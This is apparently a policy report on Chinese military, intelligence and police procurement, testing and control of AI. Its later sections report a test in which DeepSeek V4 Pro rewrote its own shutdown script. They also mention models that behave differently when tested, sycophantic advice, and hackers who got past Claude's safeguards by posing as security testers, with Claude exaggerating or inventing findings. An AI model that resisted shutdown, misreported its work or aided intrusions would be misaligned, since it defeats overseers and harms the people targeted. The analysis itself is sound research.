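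The eight-second figure is especially suspect because a missile takes longer than that to arrive. It probably refers to computing time or a simulation. If a real headquarters worked that fast, an officer would have no time to check the target, and any human approval would be a formality. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University similarly say a DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds instead of 48 hours, a claim Reuters could not verify. Both figures measure speed, but an error rate would be more useful to a commander.

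There is better evidence that DataExa sells to the military than that Tianji performs as advertised. A procurement document shows the company supplying a training platform based on a large model to a customer in Changsha. The customer may be the National University of Defense Technology, according to China: Technosphere.

In March 2026 DataExa launched MilClaw, a military version of the autonomous AI agent OpenClaw. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad answers do harm only when somebody acts on them, an agent can act on its own mistakes. China: Technosphere reproduces DataExa's diagram of the product but names no unit that has bought it.

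### One system from request to use

The best-documented purchase of a language model for intelligence work was for a system to warn of epidemics. In November 2024 a body that was probably part of the PLA published a tender for software that would search online data for early signs of infectious disease. The PLA's disease control centre very likely supervised the project. In the December bidding results, the Beijing company Zhongke Wenge ranked first and Beijing Tianguang Huitong second.

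Haver could not follow the project any further. The table lists the points at which someone could have checked the system and what is publicly known about each.

| Stage | Possible safety check | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | Set limits for missed outbreaks and false alarms | Haver describes the required components and functions but no such limits |
| Choosing a supplier | Try the competing systems on the same past outbreaks | A ranking of two bidders, with no sign of a trial |
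| Building the system | Test it on old data and correct its mistakes | None |
| Acceptance | Have someone other than the supplier test it before the army pays | None |
| Everyday use | Compare its warnings with hospital reports and record the errors | None on checks, though the buyer wanted it to complement traditional monitoring |

The last entry is modestly reassuring. If doctors and laboratories keep reporting disease as before, the army loses an early warning when the model fails but can still learn of outbreaks from their reports.

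The epidemic system would also be unusually easy to test. A team could feed it online posts from the weeks before a known outbreak to see whether it raised an alarm, then feed it posts from uneventful months and count the false alarms. There is no such record for testing software that recommends targets in a war over Taiwan. If the PLA skipped testing the epidemic system, it would be unlikely to do better with systems that are harder to test, but we can't tell from the gaps in the table whether it skipped the tests.

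### What buyers specify

Some requests set demanding accuracy standards, mostly for cameras. One required an "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million and up to 97% accuracy in recognizing a face turned 60 degrees to the side. At 97% accuracy, a gate camera that scanned 1,000 faces at that angle in a day would still make about 30 mistakes.

The clearest sign of testing in the CSET study is a request for deepfake detection software. The buyer wanted four detection models and three benchmark datasets, which would let its staff measure how many fakes each model missed. It would probably not have asked for the datasets if it had only wanted a demonstration for senior officers.

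Accuracy is harder to specify for a language model, because a summary can be mostly right and still mislead. None of the language-model requests that CSET, Haver or IANS describes sets a maximum error rate. The closest was an August 2024 request from a research institute of the China State Shipbuilding Corporation, a state-owned defence group. The institute asked for a tool that would let staff score, rank and evaluate a model's answers, but its numerical targets were for speed, such as processing at least 1,000 characters a second.

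In a notice dated 2 July, the military asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions. A model that checks records it helped to write may well repeat its own errors. The military could have avoided this by requiring a different model, or a doctor, to check the records.

Buyers pay much more attention to security. Many want Chinese hardware and software, and some have asked for tools that find backdoors. The Jamestown Foundation notes that Shanxi 100 Trust, which has won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek systems, is eligible for classified work. The requirement that models run without internet access also serves secrecy, and it would help against loss of control, since a model on an isolated network can't easily copy itself outside it. The model could still do damage inside that network. The project that set this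 requirement in May was meant to use the models to write software and build AI agents for the military's own network.

Researchers have reported few purchasing conditions about human approval. Buyers often describe a product as supporting decisions, which implies that a person makes them, but CSET quotes no request that requires an officer to confirm a target or gives someone the power to switch a system off. About two dozen of the tenders and patents that Reuters reviewed concerned drones that recognize and track targets or fly in formation with little human intervention. Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to keep weapons under human control, and military writers discuss at length how to do it, but the reported purchasing conditions don't include this promise.

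The PLA probably requires some kind of acceptance test when an AI product is delivered, because it has to decide whether the product is good enough to pay for. Whether the test goes beyond a demonstration by the supplier is unknown.

This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it may seem. The researchers were looking for capabilities the PLA wants, so they quoted requests for deepfakes and drone swarms rather than clauses about inspection. Inspection clauses may also be in unpublished contracts. CSET could probably learn a lot by searching its 9,000 documents again for terms such as "acceptance", "error rate" and "manual confirmation".

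### Hurried adoption or cheap trials

A deadline of three to six months could mean that the PLA is rushing unproven AI to its units, which would be a serious failure of care. It could also mean that the PLA is buying small trials to find out what fails before it commits, which is close to what a careful buyer should do.

Probasco and colleagues favour the second reading for many of the requests. They think the small budgets suggest that the PLA doesn't expect every project to succeed, and the short deadlines suggest that it is eager to learn what works. The accounts of TRS, another supplier, are consistent with this. In 2024 its business in intelligence from public sources earned about $3.4 million and gained 90 defence customers, according to the annual report that Haver cites. Even if all that money had come from the new customers, they would have paid less than $40,000 each on average,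 which is too little to re-equip an army.

The length of a deadline is also hard to judge without knowing the product. Three months is plenty of time to install an existing model and connect it to a unit's documents. By comparison, Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks of extra safety work. Three months for software that controls 80 aircraft would be alarming if the software were meant for combat, but unremarkable if it were meant for a simulator.

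The best evidence of haste is how quickly DeepSeek spread. Military buyers were naming the company within weeks of R1's release, before they could have tested the model thoroughly. Some of the spending also looks too large for a trial. The Jamestown Foundation found that 100 Trust had defence contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan. The hardware is a less risky purchase than the model, though, because a unit that is disappointed with DeepSeek can run another model on the same chips. McFaul and Bresnick, who worked on the study of the 9,000 requests, say there is little doubt that the PLA is moving quickly to deploy military AI as well as develop it.

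Cheap trials probably explain most of the requests better, but a trial catches only some kinds of failure. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 uses, a trial of 300 uses has only about a 26% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 uses. A short trial will expose a translation tool that garbles half its sentences, but it may well miss a targeting tool that occasionally mistakes a hospital ship for a warship. It will also miss dangerous abilities that nobody thought to look for, such as those a powerful stolen model might have.

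How the PLA responds to a disappointing trial matters more than the deadline. Haver sketches several futures for its use of AI in intelligence, which depend on whether it judges its experiments accurately. If it does, mixed results lead it to use the models cautiously on tasks they can handle, but if it misreads some of the failures, it uses the models for tasks that don't suit them. A record of cancelled projects would be good evidence that the PLA judges its experiments accurately, but armies seldom publicize cancellations. In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, and Reuters could not find out whether they were ever delivered.

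## What Chinese military writers say about trust, testing and human control

The PLA's buyers seldom mention testing in public, but Chinese defence researchers write about it often, and many of them think China does it badly. Their articles are the best evidence outsiders have of how far Chinese soldiers trust AI.

### Fifty-nine articles on what could go wrong

Bresnick studied 59 articles on obstacles to military AI, dating from 2020 to 2022. People from the PLA and its academies wrote 20, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the other 11 give no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or another part of the government, so official editors had allowed the criticism to be published.

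These articles come from an earlier period. The last was published just as ChatGPT appeared, and they deal more with drones, missiles and image recognition than with chatbots. Bresnick also searched for articles that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". That search would find writers worried about nuclear war but miss those optimistic about supply software, so the sample probably makes Chinese military researchers look more anxious than they were.

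Bresnick's table of worries about trust gives 20 examples. Eight concern explainability, or whether people can tell why a system made a recommendation. Only two concern controllability, including the fear that people may be unable to control AI systems completely. This suggests that these writers worried more about advice they couldn't check than about systems they couldn't control, though the table doesn't count every complaint.

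Some of the complaints concern practical problems with data and sensors. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy said that the military still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war in more than four decades and that its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. A system trained on exercises might therefore behave differently in battle. Sensors also had trouble telling military ships from civilian ones in crowded waters.

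Writers also complained that developers were building unmanned boats and submarines without robust military standards, and that work on combat systems went on in "scattered and chaotic conditions". They mostly wanted standards so that equipment from different makers would work together. But testers also need standards, because they can't fail a bad product without an agreed requirement to judge it against.

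The authors agreed that test and evaluation, the formal trials used to decide whether a system is fit for use, was essential, but they doubted that China had enough of it. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Trials are expensive and can be dangerous, and experts didn't know how to measure a system's "intelligence". The authors' proposals included standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles and dedicated facilities for testing unmanned equipment.

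Several writers also wanted each supplier to test its own part before the parts were joined, and the whole system to be tested afterwards. Testing the whole system matters because the chance of failure grows with each part that has to work. Suppose a strike depends on a sensor, a data link, a program that combines the data, a model that picks the target and a weapon, and each works 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, the whole chain works only about 77% of the time, and a test of any single part would not reveal this.

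Most of the experts who discussed AI's shortcomings questioned whether armies could use it responsibly in its current state. The writers generally favoured building the weapons anyway, because they saw AI as China's best chance to catch up with the United States. Bresnick also notes that the American military has many of the same problems. The articles are good evidence that people around the PLA knew about these problems, but weak evidence about whether anyone has since fixed them.

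### Language models reach the military press

*PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, soon covered language models too. In January 2025 it published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. The newspaper's editors check that articles agree with military and Party positions, according to the introduction to an English translation of that article. Any warning they print is therefore one the leadership can accept.

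In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's army, surveyed about 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper ran in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed "intelligentization", the PLA's term for building its forces around AI. Some writers explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word, so it could only answer at random on military subjects missing from its training data. Others feared that an enemy would contaminate the data.

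In *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2024) covered the technology's likely military uses and difficulties, and listed "human in the loop" among their keywords. They work at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that, like the PLA, answers to the Central Military Commission.

By 2026 the warnings had become more specific. In June, engineers at the Chengdu institute that designed China's J-20 stealth fighter published an article about hallucination, in which a language model's output includes invented facts, confidently worded. MiGFlug's *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026) describes the article second-hand, and is an unusual source because MiGFlug sells rides in fighter jets. If designers shape an aircraft around an invented figure for a foreign radar, the mistake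 could stay with the aircraft for decades.

An article in *PLA Daily* also warned about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to the South China Morning Post, the author blamed the way developers train models on human feedback, and said a sycophantic model could distort assessments, leave out alternatives and endorse a choice the commander had already made. The author was worried about sycophancy in command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, where an officer may not find out for months that the model was merely agreeing.

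Jiang Tianjiao, a civilian scholar at Fudan University, went further, telling China Daily in a March 2026 interview that language models were not predictable, stable or safe enough for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance (Yang, 2026). Jiang was commenting on a dispute between the US government and Anthropic over military use of the company's Claude models, so the remark was also a criticism of Washington.

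These later warnings reflect a better understanding of how language models fail, but they are mostly about models that give bad advice. In the articles Takagi surveyed, loss of control usually means an unmanned weapon attacking the wrong people, not a model hiding its actions from its operators.

### The Party's own reason for control

Since Mao, the Communist Party has insisted that it controls the military. Officers owe their loyalty to the Party, a political commissar serves beside the commander of each major unit, and a Party committee makes the important decisions. A weapon that chooses its own targets takes some of those decisions away from the officers, commissars and committees. The Party also can't control an AI model the way it controls officers, by promoting, watching or imprisoning them.

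This gives the PLA a motive for caution that doesn't depend on concern for civilians or public opinion, because a general would have to explain himself to Beijing if a machine started a battle that nobody ordered.

Statements that the human commander has final authority and responsibility are becoming more common in the military press. According to an analysis in the online magazine War on the Rocks, the number of *PLA Daily* articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. The share of these that explicitly make the statement grew from 4.7% to 6.1%, or from 45 articles to 153. About two-thirds of the 108 additional articles can be explained by the paper's greater coverage of AI. The rest could reflect growing concern, or authors may have learned that editors expect the statement.

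If the principle shapes practice, it should lead the PLA to check that a system stops when told to, record who approved what, and limit what a model can do without an officer. The PLA would be more suspicious of a model stolen from an American company, because its developer trained it to refuse some requests, and a Party committee would be unlikely to accept a foreign company's judgement about which orders a Chinese unit may carry out. The PLA would probably retrain the model until it obeyed, which would be careful work by the Party's standards but would also remove the safeguards against misuse.

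The principle is also limited because the Party cares most about who is in command. An AI system that let Beijing direct a distant brigade without relying on the officers in between would serve absolute command well. The doctrine is therefore a much stronger argument against weapons that act alone than against a powerful model at the centre.

### Officers the leadership does not trust

For about a decade, official military media have complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Almost no serving officer has directed troops in a large war. Xi's repeated purges of senior generals suggest that he also doubts their loyalty.

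Machine advice looks attractive to a leader with such doubts. Probasco and colleagues found the same hope in the PLA's requests for decision-support software, and some writers in *PLA Daily* have taken it much further. Takagi describes one forecast with three phases. First, a commander asks a language model about similar battles in history. Later, the model writes whole operational plans from the commander's guidance. Finally, AI dominates decisions from planning through to combat. According to the forecast, there was a good chance that AI could surpass most commanders, partly because a model had outscored 90% of candidates in the American bar exam and 99% in a biology olympiad.

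Exam scores are poor evidence for this conclusion. An exam has correct answers, and nobody changes the questions partway through to mislead the candidate, as an enemy roughly does. The conclusion may still turn out to be right, because models have improved enormously since 2023.

Other articles in the same newspaper said that people would remain in charge of the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Takagi concludes that the PLA understands the dangers well but is betting on AI anyway, because it expects new forms of war in which today's difficulties no longer matter. One article compared these difficulties to the horse manure in old London, which stopped being a problem when cars replaced carriages. Takagi likens this thinking to that of the 1920s theorists who believed bombers alone could win wars.

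Sycophancy makes the bet worse. If the software is meant to correct a weak commander, a model that agrees with him fails to do so and also makes him more confident. Officers also have a career incentive to follow the model, because they can blame it for a loss only if they followed it. Officers in any army would feel this pressure, but it must be stronger in one where a political mistake can lead to prison.

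So the leadership has reasons both to keep machines subordinate and to prefer them to its own officers. The most likely compromise is a rule that a human makes the final decision, but in practice the human nearly always accepts the machine's recommendation. In a war over Taiwan, officers might not have the time they have in peacetime to check recommendations more carefully.

### Fear of a war that outruns its commanders

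In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick (2024) described what Chinese writers said about crises in more than 50 articles. In almost every article that touched on escalation, they argued that AI would make it harder to control. The study of obstacles, published several months earlier, probably draws on many of the same articles, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

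The fear is that AI will speed up operations and leave each side less time to find out what the other intends. Commanders might then delegate some decisions to machines to keep pace. If a machine did something unexpected and nobody could quickly explain why, the other side might take it for a deliberate attack, and its own systems would respond just as fast. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale military use of AI would make crises more uncertain and harder to control. Others feared that competition would lead some countries to field systems before testing them properly.

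This contradicts established PLA thinking. Chinese military theorists have tended to believe that China can manage a conventional crisis skilfully and gain from it, and official guidance from 2013 held that measured escalation could serve political goals. A country cannot keep escalation measured if it no longer controls it. However, Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing was about to change its approach, and did not treat the articles as official guidance.

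These fears have continued into the era of large language models. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, cites Chinese analysts who think neither side could predict the other's AI-driven decisions because the systems' reasoning is opaque. They also worry that false or biased data could lead to a pre-emptive nuclear strike. But much of their anxiety is about American AI, which might locate China's missile launchers and submarines and so threaten its ability to strike back. Someone with that fear may well conclude that China should move faster on military AI.

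Probasco and colleagues also describe a problem that can arise even when the software works. The PLA wants to use AI to analyze huge amounts of public material and interpret world events for its leaders. In a crisis, governments send signals through speeches and ship movements, which they choose with human readers in mind. If a model in Beijing interpreted the arrival of an American carrier as preparation for an attack when Washington meant it as a warning, testers would find no malfunction.

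### What Beijing has put in writing

Public statements on human control have become more frequent, but their wording and their form vary a lot.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House said in a written statement that the two leaders had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (*Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*). China had resisted any such public declaration until then, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, and CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) describes a year of grinding diplomacy beforehand. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI (The Star, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024).

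The Lima wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves room for AI in early warning and in the advice that reaches a leader. A president who ordered a launch within minutes because of a model's warning of incoming missiles would have complied with it.

A few weeks later, on New Year's Eve, *PLA Daily* argued more broadly that AI should enhance human agency rather than replace it, partly to preserve accountability (The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025)). In March 2026, Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for the Ministry of National Defense, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway" (Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026)). He was answering a question about American use of AI, and the bilingual transcript shows that his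 answer was aimed largely at Washington. He objected to letting AI influence decisions about war too much, which is a higher standard than keeping a human somewhere in the process. He didn't explain which weapon systems are "relevant".

China has been less willing to sign international declarations. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, its delegation promoted a "human-centered" approach, but both China and the United States declined to join the closing declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

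Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a written list of eight outcomes. One item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers AI and provides for a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. No item on the list covers who or what may make military decisions.

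Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military use, and it presents this as Xi's statement rather than something the two men agreed.

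The claim of a military agreement comes from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who spoke on television the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes and that no "major" military operation should begin without a human being involved. These are very different promises, since most of what an army does on a given day is not a major operation. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

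Bessent may well be reporting the conversation fairly. The claim fits what the Chinese defence ministry had said in March, and Xi would have given up little by agreeing. But the only Chinese text from Shenzhen is the general sentence about human control, and neither version is backed by inspections. An intelligence analyst could use a stolen model to write reports, or a PLA hacker could use one to find a way into a network, without violating either version.

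### What military tests and frontier safety tests would each miss

"Assurance" means gathering evidence that a system will do its job in the conditions it was built for. The PLA has not published a procedure for assuring language models. *Trust But Verify*, a paper written for the US Air Force, gives an idea of what one might contain. It evaluates models on character, competence and control, with extra weight on factual reliability and on holding up under pressure. It concludes that no model is perfect but some are more "mission fit" than others.

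That phrase shows how military testing, which checks whether a model suits a mission, differs from frontier safety testing. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory check commercial models for dangers regardless of what the models are used for.

| Concern | Military assurance | Frontier safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the assigned job | Central: error rates on realistic data | Largely ignored |
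| Attack by an enemy | Jamming, false data, intrusion into networks | Jailbreaks and hijacked agents |
| Obedience | Follows orders and stops when told | Resists shutdown, or deceives its operators |
| Abilities outside the job | Probably ignored | Help with weapons or hacking, self-replication |

If a naval headquarters wanted to use a stolen general-purpose model to sort reports of ships near Taiwan, good military testers would give it thousands of old reports, add some false ones, cut its data link and count its mistakes. They would also order it to stop and check that it did. A model that passed may still be able to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The tests would miss this because nobody at a naval headquarters has a reason to ask about it, but an officer with a grudge could ask later. The model may also have detected that it was being tested and behaved differently than it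 would in real use.

Frontier safety testers would look for both of these problems. But because they test for dangerous capabilities, they could approve a model that mistakes fishing boats for missile boats in bad weather, even though that error could kill people. They would also have little to say about a model that sorts ships perfectly, but so quickly that the headquarters acts before Beijing can telephone Washington.

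The two approaches are most alike on obedience. In Concordia AI's tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro rewrote its own shutdown script, which any officer would call disobedience. A military tester who only typed "stop" at the end of a short exercise would probably never see this behavior. The test has to give the model a long task, a reason to finish it and the means to interfere with its own shutdown. Because the Party demands absolute command, the PLA has a stronger motive to adopt this test than any other frontier safety test.

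The PLA has much less reason to adopt the firms' tests for misuse, since units that want a model for attack exercises would consider its refusals faults.

Testing for deception would also require skills that were not needed for the older military proposals. A technician can score a missile seeker against a standard dataset of images with known answers. To check whether a model behaves differently when it detects no monitoring, a tester has to deceive it about being monitored, and the most visible Chinese experience of doing that is at civilian organizations.

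## What is known about AI work in the Ministry of State Security and the police

Researchers can read thousands of the army's purchase requests, but their sources on the Ministry of State Security (MSS) are limited to a newspaper's report on some internal memos, American criminal charges, one contractor's leaked files and what the ministry chooses to make public. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs China's police, is somewhat easier to study because police academics publish in journals.

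According to the US Department of Justice, the Ministry of State Security (MSS) mainly handles intelligence and counter-intelligence, while the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) handles law enforcement and public order. The two are easy to confuse because both watch for political threats and have used the same hackers.

The table ranks the evidence by how directly it shows either ministry handling AI.

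| Evidence | Whose conduct | Directness |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles on police use of DeepSeek, 2025 | MPS | Fairly high, though some of the authors are promoting the technology |
| Memos of meetings with suppliers, reported in 2023 | MSS | Fairly high on what officers wanted, nil on what they got |
| An American developer's account of hackers using its model, 2025 | An unnamed state-sponsored group | High for the group, low for the MSS |
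| Criminal charges and a contractor's leaked files, 2024–25 | Both | Low, because they mostly concern ordinary hacking |
| Warnings to the public about AI, 2025–26 | MSS | Low, because they show what the ministry knows and not what it does |

### A request for instant dossiers

In December 2023 The New York Times reported on memos of meetings between MSS officers and technology contractors during the pandemic. The officers complained that the cameras in Beijing's embassy district were not good enough for tracking foreign diplomats, military officers and spies. They wanted an AI program that would instantly compile a dossier on every person of interest in the area and analyse their habits. They proposed to feed it number plates, phone data, contacts and pictures from scores of cameras. The ministry could then pick targets and look for their networks and weaknesses.

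The memos are the closest that outsiders have come to hearing MSS officers discuss AI among themselves. But they record a customer's request for additional capabilities, and it isn't known whether any contractor built the program. The request also predates ChatGPT, so it may reveal little about how the ministry would treat a language model.

The reporting on the memos does not cover how often the program might be wrong, which matters a great deal when a ministry is looking for a few spies among many foreigners. Suppose 10,000 foreigners frequent the district and 100 of them are intelligence officers. A program that correctly flagged 90% of the officers and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would produce 585 suspects, 495 of whom were not spies. A careful service would measure those error rates before using the program's results to decide whom to follow or detain. The MSS could do this by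 running the program on foreigners it had already investigated, but nobody outside the ministry knows whether it would.

### Hackers for hire

In March 2025 American prosecutors announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals. According to Fortune (2025), eight worked for Anxun, better known as i-Soon, and two were MPS officers whom prosecutors accuse of assigning some of the company's targets. The targets included Chinese dissidents in the United States, religious organizations, a newspaper and the Defense Intelligence Agency. None of the defendants is an MSS officer, although prosecutors say the MSS was also a customer. No court has tested these claims.

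The indictment alleges that i-Soon also broke into computers on its own initiative, then sold or tried to sell the data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries. i-Soon charged them roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it got into. Payment per inbox rewards a contractor for results and gives it no reason to spend time on checks the customer will never see. The FBI (2025) argues that the system encourages indiscriminate hacking around the world and lets the Chinese government plausibly deny involvement.

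i-Soon couldn't keep its own secrets. In February 2024 someone put a trove of its material on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, as The Stack recalls. The files catalogued its apparent hacking operations and its tools for spying on people in China and abroad, according to SecurityWeek. If a firm like that had held a copy of a stolen frontier model, the same person might have been able to take it.

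In 2026, Recorded Future News reported on a later leak of technical documents that appear to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on the infrastructure of China's neighbours. According to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, the platform could also train AI to help with such attacks. Martin does not say which ministry or military unit used it. Rehearsing an attack is a form of testing, but it tests whether the attack succeeds.

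### DeepSeek in police work

Police forces are trying out DeepSeek's models. The Jamestown Foundation describes video systems that analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in real time, and pilot projects in which a model combines case data, writes incident reports and advises officers at the scene. Most of these uses were still pilots in October 2025.

The foundation adds that police mostly use DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks. Its source for this passage is a 2024 book by the political scientist Minxin Pei, which can support the point that Chinese policing still depends on a lot of manpower. But the book is poor evidence of how police use DeepSeek, because it came out before DeepSeek was well known. If the claim is true, it is reassuring, because an officer can correct a bad draft before it harms anybody.

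Some police writers want to go much further. One article praises DeepSeek's potential to identify places where trouble is developing, using data on traffic, online behaviour and the local population. This kind of software is very hard to test. If officers respond to a warning and nothing happens, they can't tell whether they prevented trouble or there was never going to be any. If they arrest someone, the arrest is recorded as a success for the software, whether or not the person had planned anything.

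Chinese police sources acknowledge concerns about data security, biased algorithms and a lack of transparency. Police in other countries have much the same concerns about AI, which relate to surveillance and casework. The concerns don't extend to a model that could design a weapon or resist its operators, which is understandable because officers want help with tasks like incident reports. A police force that received a much more capable stolen model would need to consider those risks too.

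The police also have a more visible role in AI governance than the MSS. The Ministry of Public Security helped issue the 2023 rules on generative AI. The October 2025 guidelines for government departments clearly apply to ordinary police stations, so they give local police chiefs a starting point for using AI carefully.

### The ministry's warnings to everyone else

The MSS talks about AI risk quite often. In August 2025 it warned on its WeChat account that false and biased material was contaminating AI training data. It cited research in which making 0.01% of the training text false increased harmful outputs by 11.2% (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). It also described "recursive pollution", in which false text written by one model becomes training data for the next. The ministry proposed risk assessments, closer supervision of data sources and a system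 for cleaning the data.

By that reasoning, the MSS ought to be very suspicious of stolen weights, which come without their training data.

In March 2026 the ministry published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's computer and that Chinese users nickname "the lobster". The ministry warned in the manual that the agent could spread misinformation. Posts about the manual soon passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to AI Safety in China. A week earlier, China's cybersecurity emergency team had issued a more technical warning, explaining, for example, how hidden instructions on a web page could make OpenClaw leak data.

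In June, the ministry issued a notice about relay services, which give Chinese developers access to American models not offered in mainland China. It warned that some of these services stored users' data without adequate encryption, secretly substituted cheaper models or contained backdoors. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* reports that the ministry advised developers to choose authorized platforms and protect their data.

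The minister, Chen Yixin, gave a fuller account in September 2026 in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, listing six risks. The first was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumours. The others were cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, foreign technology monopolies, disruption to how society is governed, and changes in warfare. Chen cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was transforming cyberattacks, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

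Loss of control is not one of the six. Chen comes closest to it in the passage on governing society, which in the Chinese text mentions opaque algorithms, poisoned data and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for automated decisions. Chen also says there that outsiders could take over the device permissions of agents like OpenClaw, but that danger comes from the hijacker rather than the agent itself. The omission is notable because Xi had mentioned loss of control in July, and the new governance framework, published a day after Chen's article, treats it as a core risk.

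China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen's proposals include stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster work on laws covering AI research and use. The reported proposals contain no rule for the MSS itself, and Martin notes that Chen did not address China's own use of AI in offensive hacking.

These warnings show that people in the ministry understand poisoned data, backdoors and the hijacking of agents. But the warnings are advice to citizens and companies, and they mostly reflect the ministry's job of catching spies and protecting the Party. The account also has a propaganda purpose. Greitens quotes a 2023 post that called it a platform for promoting Xi's ideas on law and national security. Even if the warnings are sincere, the ministry may still let its own hackers use insecure software.

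### The intrusions that Anthropic reported

Hackers working for the Chinese state have apparently used an American model for cyber espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign the company detected in mid-September 2025. The hackers used Claude, through Anthropic's coding tool, to target about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The hackers got around Claude's training by pretending to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences.

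Anthropic attributes the campaign to "a Chinese state-sponsored group". The report doesn't name the MSS or explain the evidence for the attribution. Such a group could belong to the MSS, the PLA's Cyberspace Force or the police, or be a contractor for any of them. Beijing routinely denies conducting such operations.

Skilled use of Claude doesn't show that a group works for an intelligence service. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used it to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Martin reports that Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

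The targets of the 2025 campaign fit the MSS well, but the hackers' methods look more like those of a contractor in a hurry. Joseph Lin, who runs an American cyber company, told a US congressional commission in *Taking a Bigger Byte* (Lin (2026)) that MSS operations often aim at foreign intelligence and long, quiet access, while other hackers, such as i-Soon, prefer speed and breadth and don't much mind exposure. The 2025 hackers sent thousands of requests, at a peak rate of several operations a second, through the servers of an American company that could read them all. The MSS may still have been the customer. It's probably the most likely single sponsor, since analysts think its hackers have overtaken the army's, but the report alone can't establish that.

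Anthropic's findings about how the hackers worked are much firmer, because the company could see what they asked and what Claude answered. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as the move from examining a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of which data to take. In one example, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving work that had taken Claude one to four hours.

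So the group kept people in charge of its main decisions. But those people were approving attacks, and nothing in the account suggests that they were watching for Claude to do something they hadn't intended. A few minutes would also be very little time to notice unintended behavior in several hours of work.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers carried on anyway, which shows they could tolerate unreliable output.

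That tolerance makes sense for hacking, where a false claim is often easy to detect. A made-up password fails when someone tries it. If the model damages a system by mistake, the system usually belongs to somebody else. False claims are much harder to detect in intelligence analysis. An invented meeting between two diplomats looks just like a real one in a report, and an analyst might not discover the error for years. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that the MSS would accept the same unreliability in its reports to China's leaders.

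The attack is better evidence of the value of outside monitoring. It eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organizations where appropriate. If the same group ran stolen weights on its own servers, Anthropic wouldn't see the requests, and the hackers wouldn't need a cover story once they had removed the model's refusals.

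### Local bureaus and contractors

How carefully the MSS handled a stolen model would depend partly on how many people worked with it. Greitens cites outside estimates of 600,000 and 800,000 staff at the ministry, the higher of which comes from an anonymous FBI official. After the reforms of 2016–17 tightened central control over local bureaus, Beijing sent teams to supervise provincial, city and county offices. But i-Soon allegedly dealt with 43 bureaus, which suggests that local state security and police offices still did a lot of their own buying.

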